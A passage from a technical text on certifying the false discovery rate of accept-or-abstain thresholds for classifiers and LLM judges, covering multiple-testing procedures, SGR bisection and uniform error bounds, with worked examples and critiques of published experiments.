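If the threshold fails and the operator tries a stricter one on the second part, the 5% failure probability no longer holds, because it covers only one test. The new threshold also depends on the second part's labels, since the operator would not have tried it if the first had passed. Testing each new version of a model on the same labels has the same flaw. An operator who wants to try several thresholds must plan for this in advance, as *I-CALM* (2026) does by dividing δ among a fixed list of thresholds.

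Keeping the threshold and labelling more items until it passes is no safer. Suppose the true FDR is just above 10% and the operator repeats the test after every newly labelled accepted item. The threshold can pass at 29 items with no errors, at 46 with one, at 61 with two, and so on. By the 89th item, the chance that it has passed at least once is about 11%, more than twice the permitted 5%. Farzaneh and Simeone note that this chance tends to one with unlimited data.

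They also describe a test that does allow repeated looks, based on the same kind of betting as the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. For a 10% target, a gambler might multiply their money by 1.05 after each correct acceptance and by 0.55 after each wrong one. If the FDR is 10% or more, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 times the initial stake is at most 5%, so the operator may check after every label and certify the threshold as soon as the money reaches that level. In the running example, 285 correct and 15 wrong acceptances multiply the stake by about 139, which is more than enough to certify. However, with these bets, a threshold without any errors needs 62 accepted items to be certified instead of 29.

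## Testing a list of candidate thresholds

An operator who plans to test several thresholds must decide how strict each test will be before looking at any label. The general method is *Learn then Test*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues circulated in 2021. A model learns from its training data, and the operator then tests settings of the finished model on the calibration sample. Farzaneh and Simeone built their 2026 monograph around this method, and most of the certified thresholds in recent work on judge models come from a version of it.

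### From p-values to one threshold

The recipe has five steps:

1. The operator fixes a list of N thresholds without using the calibration labels.
2. Each threshold gets a null hypothesis, which is that its FDR exceeds α. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold.
3. The operator computes a p-value for each threshold. For right-or-wrong verdicts this is the exact binomial p-value.
4. A multiple-testing procedure turns the N p-values into a set of certified thresholds, while keeping the family-wise error rate at or below δ.
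5. The operator deploys any certified threshold. If there are none, the system accepts nothing.

Most operators will want the lowest certified threshold, because it accepts the most items. They may also compare the certified thresholds on some other measure, such as cost, and compute that measure on the same calibration labels. This looks like the double use of data that spoils the uncorrected rule, but here it is safe. Call a calibration sample unlucky if the procedure certifies at least one bad threshold. The family-wise error rate is the probability of an unlucky sample, so it is at most δ. In every other sample all the certified thresholds meet the target, and so does whichever one the operator picks, for whatever reason. Therefore

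P( FDR(t̂) > α ) ≤ P( at least one certified threshold is bad ) ≤ δ.

The observed share of errors at t̂ is still biased, so the operator in the running example may report that the FDR is at most 10%, but not that it is 5%.

The recipe also handles several requirements at once. Suppose the judge model must keep its FDR below 10% and accept at least a fifth of all verdicts. A threshold is bad if it misses either requirement, and the larger of the two requirements' p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the threshold is bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this method for an object detector with three error limits.

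Farzaneh and Simeone let any tuning method propose the list. That works as long as the tuning doesn't use the calibration labels.

### Dividing the failure probability equally

The Bonferroni correction certifies every threshold whose p-value is at most δ/N. Each bad threshold is then certified with probability at most δ/N. There are at most N bad thresholds, so by the union bound, the probability of certifying any of them is at most δ, however strongly the p-values depend on each other.

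In the running example, 15 of 300 accepted verdicts are wrong and p ≈ 0.0013. With 100 thresholds on the list, the cutoff is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so the threshold fails. Its Clopper–Pearson bound at the corrected level is 10.5%, just above the target. The threshold would have passed on a list of 39 or fewer thresholds. The table shows how longer lists affect a threshold that accepts 300 calibration items.

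| Thresholds on the list | Cutoff for each p-value | Errors allowed among 300 | Chance of passing if the true FDR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 18 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 16 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 13 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 11 | 18% |

The number of allowed errors falls slowly, but the chance of passing falls fast because the allowance soon drops below the 15 errors expected at an FDR of 5%. The correction is also stricter than necessary. It accounts for N separate chances of a lucky result, but neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items, so their lucky results tend to occur together. A list of 1,000 thresholds on one score therefore carries much less risk of a lucky result than 1,000 unrelated tests would.

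The corrected Clopper–Pearson bounds hold simultaneously at all N thresholds, so an operator who picks a certified threshold can quote its bound, which may be well below the target.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the multiple-testing correction by testing the thresholds in an order that the operator sets in advance. For a threshold on a single score, the natural order runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The operator tests each one at the full level δ, certifies it if it passes, and stops at the first failure.

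The proof depends only on the first bad threshold in the order, because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without reaching and passing that one. That threshold's p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ, so the family-wise error rate is also at most δ, however long the list is. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the rate equals the probability that this first bad threshold passes. Strictly speaking, that probability is an upper limit, because the procedure may stop earlier at a good threshold.

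In the running example, 0.0013 is far below 0.05, so the threshold passes under this procedure if every stricter threshold on the list also passed. That condition can fail in two ways.

The strictest thresholds may accept too few items to pass the test. If the first threshold on the list accepts five calibration items and all five are right, its p-value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Testing then stops, and the operator can't certify any threshold on the list. With a target of 10%, the first threshold must accept at least 29 items to pass, and if it accepts exactly 29, all of them must be right. Suppose the true FDR near the top of the score range is 2%. A first threshold that accepts 30 items passes in 55% of samples, while one that accepts 100 can pass with up to four errors and does so in 95%. Starting at a lower threshold loses little, because an operator who wants to accept many items would not have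 used the strictest ones. The starting point must not depend on the calibration labels, but the operator can set it from the scores of other, unlabelled items.

The other danger is that errors cluster among the highest-scoring verdicts. Suppose, as in an earlier variant of the running example, that 10 of the 15 errors fall among the top 100. A threshold that accepts those 100 has an observed error share of 10% and a p-value of 0.58, so testing stops there and never reaches the threshold that accepts 300. Bonferroni with ten candidates would have certified that threshold because it tests each one separately. Fixed-sequence testing keeps its guarantee even when the FDR isn't monotone, but the FDR must be close to monotone for the method to find a useful threshold.

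An operator who uses this procedure should also report only the 10% target, not the 7.6% Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section. Passing the test at the full level δ shows that the FDR is at most 10%, but the 7.6% bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and this procedure uses the data to choose where to stop.

### Several starting points

The multi-start version lies between these two procedures. The operator picks several starting points, divides δ equally among them, and runs a separate sequence from each towards looser thresholds. With five starts, at thresholds that accept roughly 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 items, each test has a cutoff of 0.01. The cluster of confident errors stops the first sequence immediately, but the third starts at the threshold that accepts 300 items, where the p-value of 0.0013 passes. The stricter cutoff allows 18 errors instead of 21.

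Graphical testing generalises fixed-sequence testing. Each threshold starts with a share of δ, and arrows show where that share goes if the threshold passes. In fixed-sequence testing, the first threshold starts with all of δ, which moves to the next threshold after each pass. In the fallback procedure, each threshold has its own share and also receives whatever the previous threshold had if that one passes. With five thresholds and 1% each, the fourth has a cutoff of 4% if the first three have passed. If the third fails, testing continues, but the fourth has only its own 1%.

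Graphs help most when a system has two thresholds, because pairs have no single natural order. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an image classifier that first rejects unfamiliar images and then returns a list of plausible labels for the rest. Its two thresholds had about a million possible combinations, so at δ = 10% Bonferroni would have tested each one at a p-value cutoff of about one in ten million. With 8,000 calibration images, they report that the graphical procedure exceeded a limit in 10% of the random splits, the most that δ allows.

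An analyst who can't draw a sensible graph by hand can use some of the labels to choose the testing order. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, split the calibration sample in two. On the first part, they discard every setting that another setting beats on all objectives, and rank the rest by p-value. On the second part, they run a fixed-sequence test in that order. They designed the method for language models that save computation by skipping layers, attention heads or parts of the input, with a separate threshold for each. As with ordinary sample splitting, the labels in the first part provide no evidence for the certificate, but the second part can test a sequence of settings instead of just one.

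### The original experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the recipe on the MS-COCO photographs, aiming to keep the per-photograph FDR at or below 20% with δ = 10%. They used 4,000 photographs for calibration, 1,000 more for checking, and a list of 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits.

They describe the gain of fixed-sequence testing over Bonferroni as large. They also report the number of labels returned in a second run with a looser limit of 50%, where the gain is slight. The median photograph received six labels under fixed-sequence testing and five under Bonferroni, and the 90th percentile was 13 under both. With 4,000 photographs, even a strict cutoff requires only a small margin below the limit.

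A second experiment used ImageNet and a classifier that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The limit on the error rate among answered images was 15%, again with δ = 10%, and there were 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for checking. If a threshold accepts 4,000 of the calibration images, fixed-sequence testing can certify it with an observed error rate of up to about 14.3%, while Bonferroni over 1,001 thresholds requires a rate of at most about 12.9%. This difference is modest with thousands of labels but much larger with a few hundred.

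In this experiment they dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images, to keep the sequence of tests from stopping at the top of the list. At these settings, a threshold that accepts 25 images passes only if it makes at most one error. The calibration scores, but not the labels, determine which thresholds are dropped, so the list is not quite fixed in advance. The effect is probably small, and a list based on other images' scores would avoid it.

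### Judge models that abstain

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a procedure that Jung, Brahman and Choi published in 2025 for judge models that compare two responses. The procedure uses fixed-sequence testing to set the confidence threshold, starting from a value such as 0.999 and moving down. If the judge is not confident enough, the case goes to a stronger judge, and the last judge in the chain may abstain.

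Confidence is usually measured by prompting the model to imitate several human annotators and averaging the results. Jin and colleagues replaced this measure with a small neural network, trained on about 3,000 further examples per dataset to rank verdicts people agree with above verdicts they disagree with. They then calibrated on 500 items with a required agreement of 85% (α = 15%) and δ = 10%, over 1,000 random splits. The table gives their results for a chain of three judges. "Success" is the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts reached 85% agreement on the test items.

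| Dataset | Verdicts accepted, learned confidence | Success, learned confidence | Success, imitated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38% | 95% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56% | 93% | 90% |
| TL;DR | 48% | 79% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF | 37% | 52% | 47% |

Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 85% never succeeded on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF, so the testing clearly helps. But with δ = 10%, the testing should succeed at least 90% of the time, and it fell well short on two datasets. With a second chain of judges, it did not reach 90% on any of the four datasets.

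Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, and treat a steady rise as an assumption of the guarantee. But the proof of fixed-sequence testing doesn't require one. An uneven score should make testing stop early and reduce coverage without raising the failure probability above 10%, so something else must explain the 52% success rate. Noise in the test items is probably part of the reason, since a threshold with true agreement just above 85% will show less than 85% on many test sets. The chain of judges may matter more. If each of three judges has its own test at 10%, the chance that at least one threshold is bad can approach 30%. Later judges also receive only the cases that were difficult for earlier ones, so a certificate based on all calibration items wouldn't cover them.

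*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) uses a judge model to decide whether factual answers are correct. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, with a second threshold for the second attempt. The main method computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound for every pair of thresholds that occurs among the calibration scores. Of the pairs whose bound meets the target, it picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. This method does not correct for the number of pairs. The paper acknowledges this and adds a Bonferroni version that does.

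With 1,000 calibration questions, there are up to a million pairs, so the cutoff can be as low as 0.00000005. The next table shows the share of verdicts the system accepts when Qwen3-8B judges its own answers.

| Dataset | Target 10%, uncorrected | Target 10%, Bonferroni | Target 20%, uncorrected | Target 20%, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
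| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

The paper's claim that the correction loses almost nothing on TriviaQA and PopQA holds only at the looser targets. At the 10% target, the correction removes almost everything. To pass at that target, a pair that accepts 630 of the 1,000 calibration verdicts needs an observed error share of at most about 8% without the correction and about 4% with it.

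The paper supports the uncorrected version by reporting that the FDR on the test half stayed at or below the target in every setting. But those figures are averages over 100 splits, and the guarantee was that at most 5% of calibration samples lead to a bad choice. For one judge on TriviaQA, the average was 9% against a target of 10%, and the paper puts the typical spread between splits at one to two percentage points. Well over 5% of splits could therefore exceed the target, even if part of the spread is noise in the test half. The uncorrected search is probably not far wrong here, but these results don't show that it meets the guarantee.

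A million tests are also unnecessary. A fixed grid of 20 values for each threshold has 400 pairs, and a pair that accepts 630 verdicts would then pass with an error share of about 5.7%. Ordering the pairs using one part of the sample, as Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do, would avoid the correction altogether.

### A fixed family of 315 rules

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) shows that a Bonferroni correction can work with a moderately long list. Gogulapati compares five uncertainty scores to find which best indicates when an image classifier should abstain. The candidate thresholds for each score are 21 evenly spaced quantiles from a separate set of 1,000 images, so the list doesn't depend on the calibration sample. With three calibration sizes, there are 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, and each gets a Clopper–Pearson bound at a failure probability of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.

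The classifier gets 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, and the target is an error rate of 5% among accepted images. With all 1,000 calibration images, the best rule based on entropy (a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are) accepted 846, of which the classifier got 15 wrong. The corrected bound on the error rate is 4.0%, compared with 2.7% without any correction. Planning only for the 21 entropy thresholds at this sample size would have given a bound of about 3.5%, so comparing five scores and three sample sizes under one guarantee raises the bound by about half a percentage point. On the 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 85%, and the classifier got 2.1% of those wrong.

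| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 71% accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Distance from typical images of the class | not certified | not certified | 62% |
| Both, plus the highest class probability | not certified | 68% | 81% |

The failures at 250 images follow from the number of accepted images a rule needs. At this cutoff, a rule can certify 5% only if it accepts at least 171 images with no errors, or 220 with one. Entropy rules could meet this requirement because the errors were near the bottom of the entropy ranking. Some errors ranked higher under the distance score, so with only 250 images none of its rules could pass. A poor score is therefore a bigger problem when there are few labeled images.

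The comparison uses one trained classifier and one dataset, so the scores may rank differently with other classifiers or datasets. The certificates require only independent draws from one population, which is a plausible assumption here because both sets of images come from the same collection.

### Bisection over the sample's own scores

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a way to test few thresholds without giving up a fine search. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), uses the calibration scores themselves as candidates and finds its way among them by bisection. With m calibration items, it works as follows:

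1. Sort the items by score and take the middle score as the threshold.
2. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among the accepted items, with failure probability δ/k, where k is log₂(m) rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards looser thresholds. Otherwise move halfway towards stricter ones.
4. Repeat until k tests are done, and return the last threshold with its bound.

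For the running example, k = 10 and the cutoff is 0.005. The algorithm first tests a threshold that accepts 500 verdicts. If that fails, it tries 250, and if 250 passes, it tries 375. A threshold that accepts 300 verdicts with 15 errors would pass, since its p-value of 0.0013 is below 0.005, but it would fail under a Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 observed scores. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, bisection also doesn't require the highest thresholds, which accept very few verdicts, to pass first. The last threshold tested may have failed, in which case its bound exceeds the target, so an operator should keep the last one that passed.

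Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 images for calibration, 5,000 for checking, and δ = 0.1%. These are three of their six targets:

| Target | Errors in the calibration sample | Errors on the test images | Test images accepted | Printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 79% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 85% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96% | 4.91% |

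The printed bounds appear to be too low. In the first row, the algorithm accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got 31 wrong. With δ = 0.1% divided among 13 tests, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, so it would not have certified the 1% target. Even without dividing δ, the bound would be about 1.3%. The test errors stayed below the printed bounds in all six rows, but one split can't verify a failure probability of one in a thousand. The ImageNet guarantee of a 2% error rate may also be too optimistic, because it came from the same routine.

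Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, apply SGR to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where a wrong identification can misdirect a diagnosis. The software accepts an identification if its confidence passes the threshold, and an error means that the true molecule is missing from the top candidates. They describe SGR as computing a bound at each candidate threshold and choosing the threshold that accepts the most identifications. This search needs a correction for every candidate threshold, not only the few that bisection visits. Laboratories also often record several spectra of the same compound. If these end up together in the calibration sample, the errors may cluster, which would make the binomial bound too low.

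### When log₂(m) corrections are enough

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats each tested threshold as fixed, bounds its failure probability by δ/k, and adds these bounds over the k tests. But only the first threshold is independent of the labels. Whether each later threshold is looser or stricter than the one before it depends on the labels, so any of the m scores could be tested at some step. A union bound over every threshold that might be tested has about m terms instead of k.

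The smaller correction can still be justified if the operator fixes the grid in advance and the true FDR never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Every good threshold is then stricter than every bad one. A search that correctly passed each good threshold it tested and failed each bad one would test at most k thresholds, and these would depend only on the population, not on the sample.

If a real search certifies a bad threshold, then before its first wrong certificate it failed every bad threshold it tested. It also passed every good one, because after failing a good threshold it would have moved to stricter ones, which are all good, and could never have reached a bad one. So until the first wrong certificate, the real search follows the same path as the search with perfect answers. That certificate is therefore for one of at most k thresholds that don't depend on the sample. Each of these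 passes with probability at most δ/k if it is bad, so the probability that the search certifies a bad threshold is at most δ.

Without monotonicity, a good threshold that fails its test by chance can send the search towards stricter thresholds that are bad. Suppose only the middle threshold in a grid of seven is good. Bisection makes three tests, but any of four bad thresholds could be the first to be wrongly certified, two on each side of the middle. With a cutoff of δ/3 for each test, the union bound is 4δ/3, which is 6.7% when δ is 5%. If good and bad thresholds alternate on a grid of 1,023, bisection makes ten tests, but any of 512 bad thresholds could be the first to be wrongly certified, so the bound is useless. The real failure probability may be much lower, since a single run tests only one of the 512. But the proof no longer shows that it is below δ, even though Geifman and El-Yaniv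 state that their theorem holds for any confidence score.

SGR takes its thresholds from the observed scores, so the thresholds on the path vary with the sample. This leaves a further gap even when the FDR is monotone. One simple repair is to take the grid from the scores of other, unlabelled items, as Gogulapati does, and run the bisection on that grid. This keeps the small correction but relies on monotonicity. The other is to correct for all m observed scores, which requires no assumption about the shape of the FDR. Each test should then leave out the item that supplied the threshold. Given that item, the other m − 1 are still independent draws, so the number of errors among those accepted follows a binomial distribution. The same argument works for pairs of thresholds, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, if each test leaves out the two items that supplied the pair.

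Fixed-sequence testing can use observed scores without any correction, as long as its starting point is fixed. Let t* be the first bad threshold below the start. The accepted set changes only at observed scores, so the set at t* is the same as at the last observed score before it. A scan that moves down through every observed score and stops at the first failure can certify a bad threshold only if that set passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ because t* doesn't depend on the sample. For one score with few confident errors, such a scan is hard to improve on because it searches as finely as the data allow and tests every threshold at the full 5% level.

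## Error bounds that hold at every threshold at once

A test certifies thresholds against one target, which the operator has to set beforehand. Farzaneh and Simeone likewise start from a fixed tolerated risk. Many operators would rather see how the error rate changes with the threshold and then decide what to tolerate. For that they need a simultaneous bound U(t) on the whole error curve, with

P( FDR(t) ≤ U(t) for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

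The operator can then study the curve, settle on a threshold t̂, report U(t̂) as the limit on its FDR, and change their mind next week without a new failure probability. (The limit applies to the population FDR; the errors in one finite batch need simultaneous bounds of their own.)

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

The classical tool is an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW) published in 1956. Let A(t) be the share of the population that passes threshold t, and Â(t) the share of the n calibration items that passes it. If the items are independent draws, then

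P( A(t) ≥ Â(t) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The same margin works for an upper bound. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured this form in 1958, and Massart proved it in 1990 under a mild restriction on δ. Reeve (2024) removed that restriction in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*.

The margin doesn't depend on the number of thresholds, so it stays the same even for infinitely many. It also equals the margin that the basic Hoeffding bound gives for a single threshold. With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, both are 3.9 percentage points.

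Reeve's proof uses a betting game much like the one behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. Given that k items pass a threshold, the number that also pass a stricter one is binomial. As the threshold rises, a gambler can therefore bet at fair odds that more items will keep passing than the population share predicts. As in the earlier game, the gambler's money reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and it would reach 1/δ if the gap between Â(t) and A(t) were large enough at any t. Because one game covers all the thresholds, the proof doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for testing each one separately.

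Nguyen and colleagues extended the inequality to any monotone loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a photograph's objects that a classifier misses. Their margin is

√(ln(e/δ) / 2n),

or 4.5 points in the same setting. (The paper's first display of the theorem omits the factor e, but the proof and the resulting bounds include it.) The factor is unnecessary when the loss is always 0 or 1. It may come from the proof more than from the problem, since the paper also shows that in large samples a graded loss is no noisier than a 0-or-1 loss with the same average.

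### Dividing two bounds

The FDR isn't monotone, but it is a ratio of two quantities that are: FDR(t) = W(t)/A(t), where W(t) is the share of all items that are both wrong and accepted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest bounding the numerator from above and the denominator from below. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so

U(t) = (Ŵ(t) + m) / (Â(t) − m), with m = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

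For 1,000 verdicts and δ = 5%, m is 4.3 points. In the running example the system accepts 30% of the verdicts, and 1.5% of all verdicts are both wrong and accepted. This gives

U = (1.5% + 4.3%) / (30% − 4.3%) = 22.5%.

The factor e is unnecessary for right-or-wrong verdicts. Including it would make the margin 4.8 points and the bound 25%. With or without it, the bound is far above the 10% target and the 7.6% Clopper–Pearson bound for a threshold fixed in advance.

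A stricter threshold might accept 5% of the verdicts, with the same 5% of those wrong. The numerator is then at most 0.25% + 4.3%, or about 4.5%, while the denominator could be as low as 0.7%. Their ratio is above 600%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A fixed-threshold bound on those 50 accepted verdicts would be 12% with two errors and 15% with three.

A small change to the construction tightens the bound slightly. The FDR also equals W/(W + R), where R is the share of items that are right and accepted. R is monotone too, so the operator can bound W from above and R from below. The margins then cancel in the denominator, and the bound becomes (Ŵ + m)/Â, or 19.3% in the running example. At the strict threshold it is 91%, which is still too loose to be useful.

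### Why the margin is too wide

Two problems arise here, neither caused by the number of thresholds. The first is that the DKW margin is wide enough to cover a share near 50%, where sampling noise is greatest. The wrong-and-accepted share is only 1.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in samples of 1,000, so the 4.3-point margin equals about eleven standard deviations.

Second, dividing by the accepted fraction A enlarges the margin, from m on the scale of all items to roughly m/A on the scale of accepted items. A fixed-threshold test uses only the accepted items, so its margin grows more slowly, as 1/√A. With 30% accepted, the margin grows by a factor of 3.3 under division and 1.8 under the fixed-threshold test. With 5% accepted, the factors are 20 and 4.5.

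Bonferroni-corrected Clopper–Pearson bounds are cruder simultaneous bounds. *SIFT* (2026), which verifies the step-by-step reasoning of language models, uses them and picks the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. The table compares the approaches when 5% of the accepted items are wrong, with 1,000 labels and δ = 5%.

| Accepted items | Wrong | One threshold, fixed in advance | Clopper–Pearson at 1,000 fixed thresholds | DKW bounds, divided |
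|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 6.5% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| 300 | 15 | 7.6% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 19% | 84% |

The Clopper–Pearson margin, corrected for a thousand thresholds, is therefore smaller than the DKW margin, even though the correction ignores the overlap between thresholds and DKW was designed to exploit it. DKW gives the smaller margin for shares near one half (3.9 points, compared with about 6 for the corrected Clopper–Pearson), but error rates acceptable for deployment are seldom in that range.

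More labels help, but slowly. To certify 10% with DKW at the running example's observed rates, the operator would need about 9,900 labels.

### Narrower margins and their price

The DKW band has the same width everywhere. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) points out that variable-width bands can be much narrower at the ends of a distribution. A threshold that accepts few items is at one of those ends.

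Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, proved that at all but the most extreme thresholds, the margin can shrink with the square root of the share being estimated. They also proved that no inequality can improve on this except in the constants. But they don't specify the constants, so an operator can't compute a bound from their theorem.

Reeve gives a version with explicit constants. Its adaptivity requires an extra logarithmic term, which for 1,000 items and a good choice of its tuning constant has the same effect as dividing the failure probability by about 240. In the running example, this version limits the wrong-and-accepted share to 4.0%, compared with 5.8% for DKW. For the accepted share, the extra term loosens the bound more than the adaptivity tightens it, so the operator should keep the DKW bound there. Together, the two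 bounds limit the FDR to about 16%. At the threshold that accepts 5% of the verdicts, using the adaptive version for both shares limits the FDR to about 79%.

Relative-deviation bounds come from learning theory and rest on the same idea. As *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) explains, their margin has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and scales with the error rate, and another that shrinks like 1/n. The bounds are therefore tighter than standard ones when errors are rare, provided the sample is large enough for the second term to be small. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) quotes an explicit version. For thresholds on a single score, the margin around an observed share p̂ is

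2√(p̂c/n) + 4c/n, with c = ln(2n + 1) + ln(4/δ).

With n = 1,000, p̂ = 1.5% and a failure probability of 2.5%, the first term is 2.8 percentage points and the second is 5.1. Their sum is larger than the DKW margin that the inequality was meant to improve on. At this error share, the inequality gives a smaller margin than DKW only from around 30,000 labels.

Restricting the range of thresholds can tighten the bound more. Nobody will deploy a threshold that accepts nearly everything from a mediocre model, so the bound doesn't need to cover it. Reeve's main theorem holds over any interval fixed in advance, with a margin that depends on the population shares inside it. If no threshold in the interval wrongly accepts more than 3% of all items, the margin for the wrong-and-accepted share falls from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the FDR bound in the running example falls to about 11%. The operator doesn't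 know that 3% figure and would have to use part of δ to establish it.

### Resampling the error curve

Nguyen and colleagues get tighter margins from the bootstrap, which estimates the noise in a sample by resampling it. In their basic method, risk resampling, they draw n items with replacement from the calibration sample, recompute the error curve, and record the largest amount by which the original curve exceeds the new one at any threshold. They repeat this many times and use the 1 − δ quantile of these gaps as the margin. The errors at neighbouring thresholds rise and fall together in each resample, so the method accounts for the overlap between thresholds. The margin is also smaller when the loss varies little.

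Restricted risk resampling adds a limit r on the observed error, above which the operator has no interest in a threshold:

1. Resample the whole curve and find a two-sided margin g that fails with a small probability, such as 1%.
2. Keep every threshold whose observed error is at most r + 2g.
3. Resample again over only these thresholds, and take the one-sided margin that fails with the remaining probability, such as 9%.

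The final bound covers all thresholds with an observed error of at most r. The first two steps are necessary because this set depends on the data. If g holds, every threshold in the set has a true error of at most r + g, and every threshold with a true error of at most r + g is kept in step 2. The thresholds that meet this limit on true error form a fixed set, which contains the first set and is contained in the set from step 2. A margin computed over the step 2 set is therefore also valid for the first set.

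The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the failure probability approaches δ as the sample grows but is not guaranteed to be close to δ at any particular sample size. It might go wrong for a very accurate model. If the calibration sample contains no errors, no resample will contain any either, and the margin will be zero, whereas an exact binomial bound would still be well above zero.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated data and on the MS-COCO photographs, with δ = 10%, r = 10% and 20,000 runs. The finite-sample bound was extremely conservative. Both resampling methods had about the right failure rate at moderate sample sizes, and the restricted version gave the tighter bound. In the experiment where a fixed-threshold bound failed 14% of the time, restricted resampling controlled the failure rate. At 500 images, its bound was only about one percentage point looser on average,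 which seems acceptable.

These results transfer only partly to a system that accepts or abstains. One of the four error rates in the experiments was an FDR, but it was computed per photograph, and the method had to make it monotone first. At each threshold, the method replaces a photograph's error share with the highest share at that threshold or any stricter one. If the top-scoring label is wrong, the photograph then counts as 100% wrong at every threshold loose enough to include that label, even if the next nine labels are right. To reduce this effect, Nguyen and colleagues propose averaging the losses over small groups of photographs before making them monotone. They describe the ratio W/A for abstaining classifiers but report no experiment on it.

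### Uniform bounds against tests

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared their tests with their own uniform bound, which is variance-sensitive and uses recent inequalities to improve its constants. They still call the bound's practical performance "quite poor". In one simulation with 5,000 data points, the true error was V-shaped over 1,000 thresholds. With a 20% target, fixed-sequence testing and Bonferroni both certified thresholds, but the uniform bound certified none. For the FDR, they found the bound heavily conservative until the sample size reaches the order of 100,000.

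The gap between the uniform bound and fixed-sequence testing can close when the limit is loose. In the MS-COCO run with the 50% limit, the uniform bound returned a median of five labels per photograph and a 90th percentile of 12, compared with six and 13 for fixed-sequence testing.

Their explanation is that a uniform bound solves a harder problem than necessary. It has to limit the error everywhere on a continuum, while a test only has to determine whether the error at some listed thresholds is below α. This is surely part of the reason, but Clopper–Pearson bounds on a grid of 1,000 thresholds also limit the error at every one of them, and they do much better than DKW in the running example. Most of the loss in that example comes from inequalities that are loose when errors are rare.

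A better-built band narrows the difference. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, select cancer patients who are unlikely to have an adverse event within a few months. A wrong acceptance is a selected patient who does have one, and the target is 10%. They simulated outcomes from the records of 7,000 lung cancer patients, and calibrated on 1,000 patients at a time with δ = 10% and 200 candidate thresholds. They compared three rules:

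- an uncorrected rule, which computes an ordinary bound at each threshold and takes the loosest that passes;
- a uniform band, which uses a form of bootstrap to allow for the correlation between thresholds;
- fixed-sequence testing from two starting points.

The uncorrected rule selected the most patients, but its true error rate exceeded the target in an estimated 19% of samples at the three-month horizon. The other two methods, testing and the uniform band, exceeded the target in no more than the permitted 10% of samples, and testing selected more patients than the uniform band. All three rely on large-sample approximations, partly because some patients leave the study before their outcome is known.

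With few calibration patients, the ranking of the two valid methods reversed, and testing lost more selections than the uniform band. Noisy estimates made testing stop at an early threshold, which doesn't happen with a uniform band or Bonferroni.

### When the target depends on the data

Bounding the whole curve is useful mainly when the operator doesn't yet know what α should be. If α is fixed and a sensible testing order exists, there is little reason to do it. An undecided operator might accept 10% if the system could then handle a third of the traffic, but prefer 5% if that meant losing only a few acceptances. With a test, an operator who fails at 10% and then tries 12% on the same labels adds a second chance of error. With a simultaneous bound, the operator can compare the options and choose any of them without weakening the guarantee.

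Sample splitting is the main alternative to a bound that holds at every threshold. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses it to let a decision-maker choose a setting after seeing an estimated trade-off between errors and costs. Nguyen and colleagues say neither approach is better in general. For a single decision in the running example, an even split gives a bound of 8.6% or 9.4%, much tighter than the 22.5% from DKW.

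Splitting the data allows only one evaluation on the held-out data. Simultaneous bounds hold at every threshold, so they suit a classifier that several departments run at different sensitivities, or one whose threshold must change whenever another component of the system changes.

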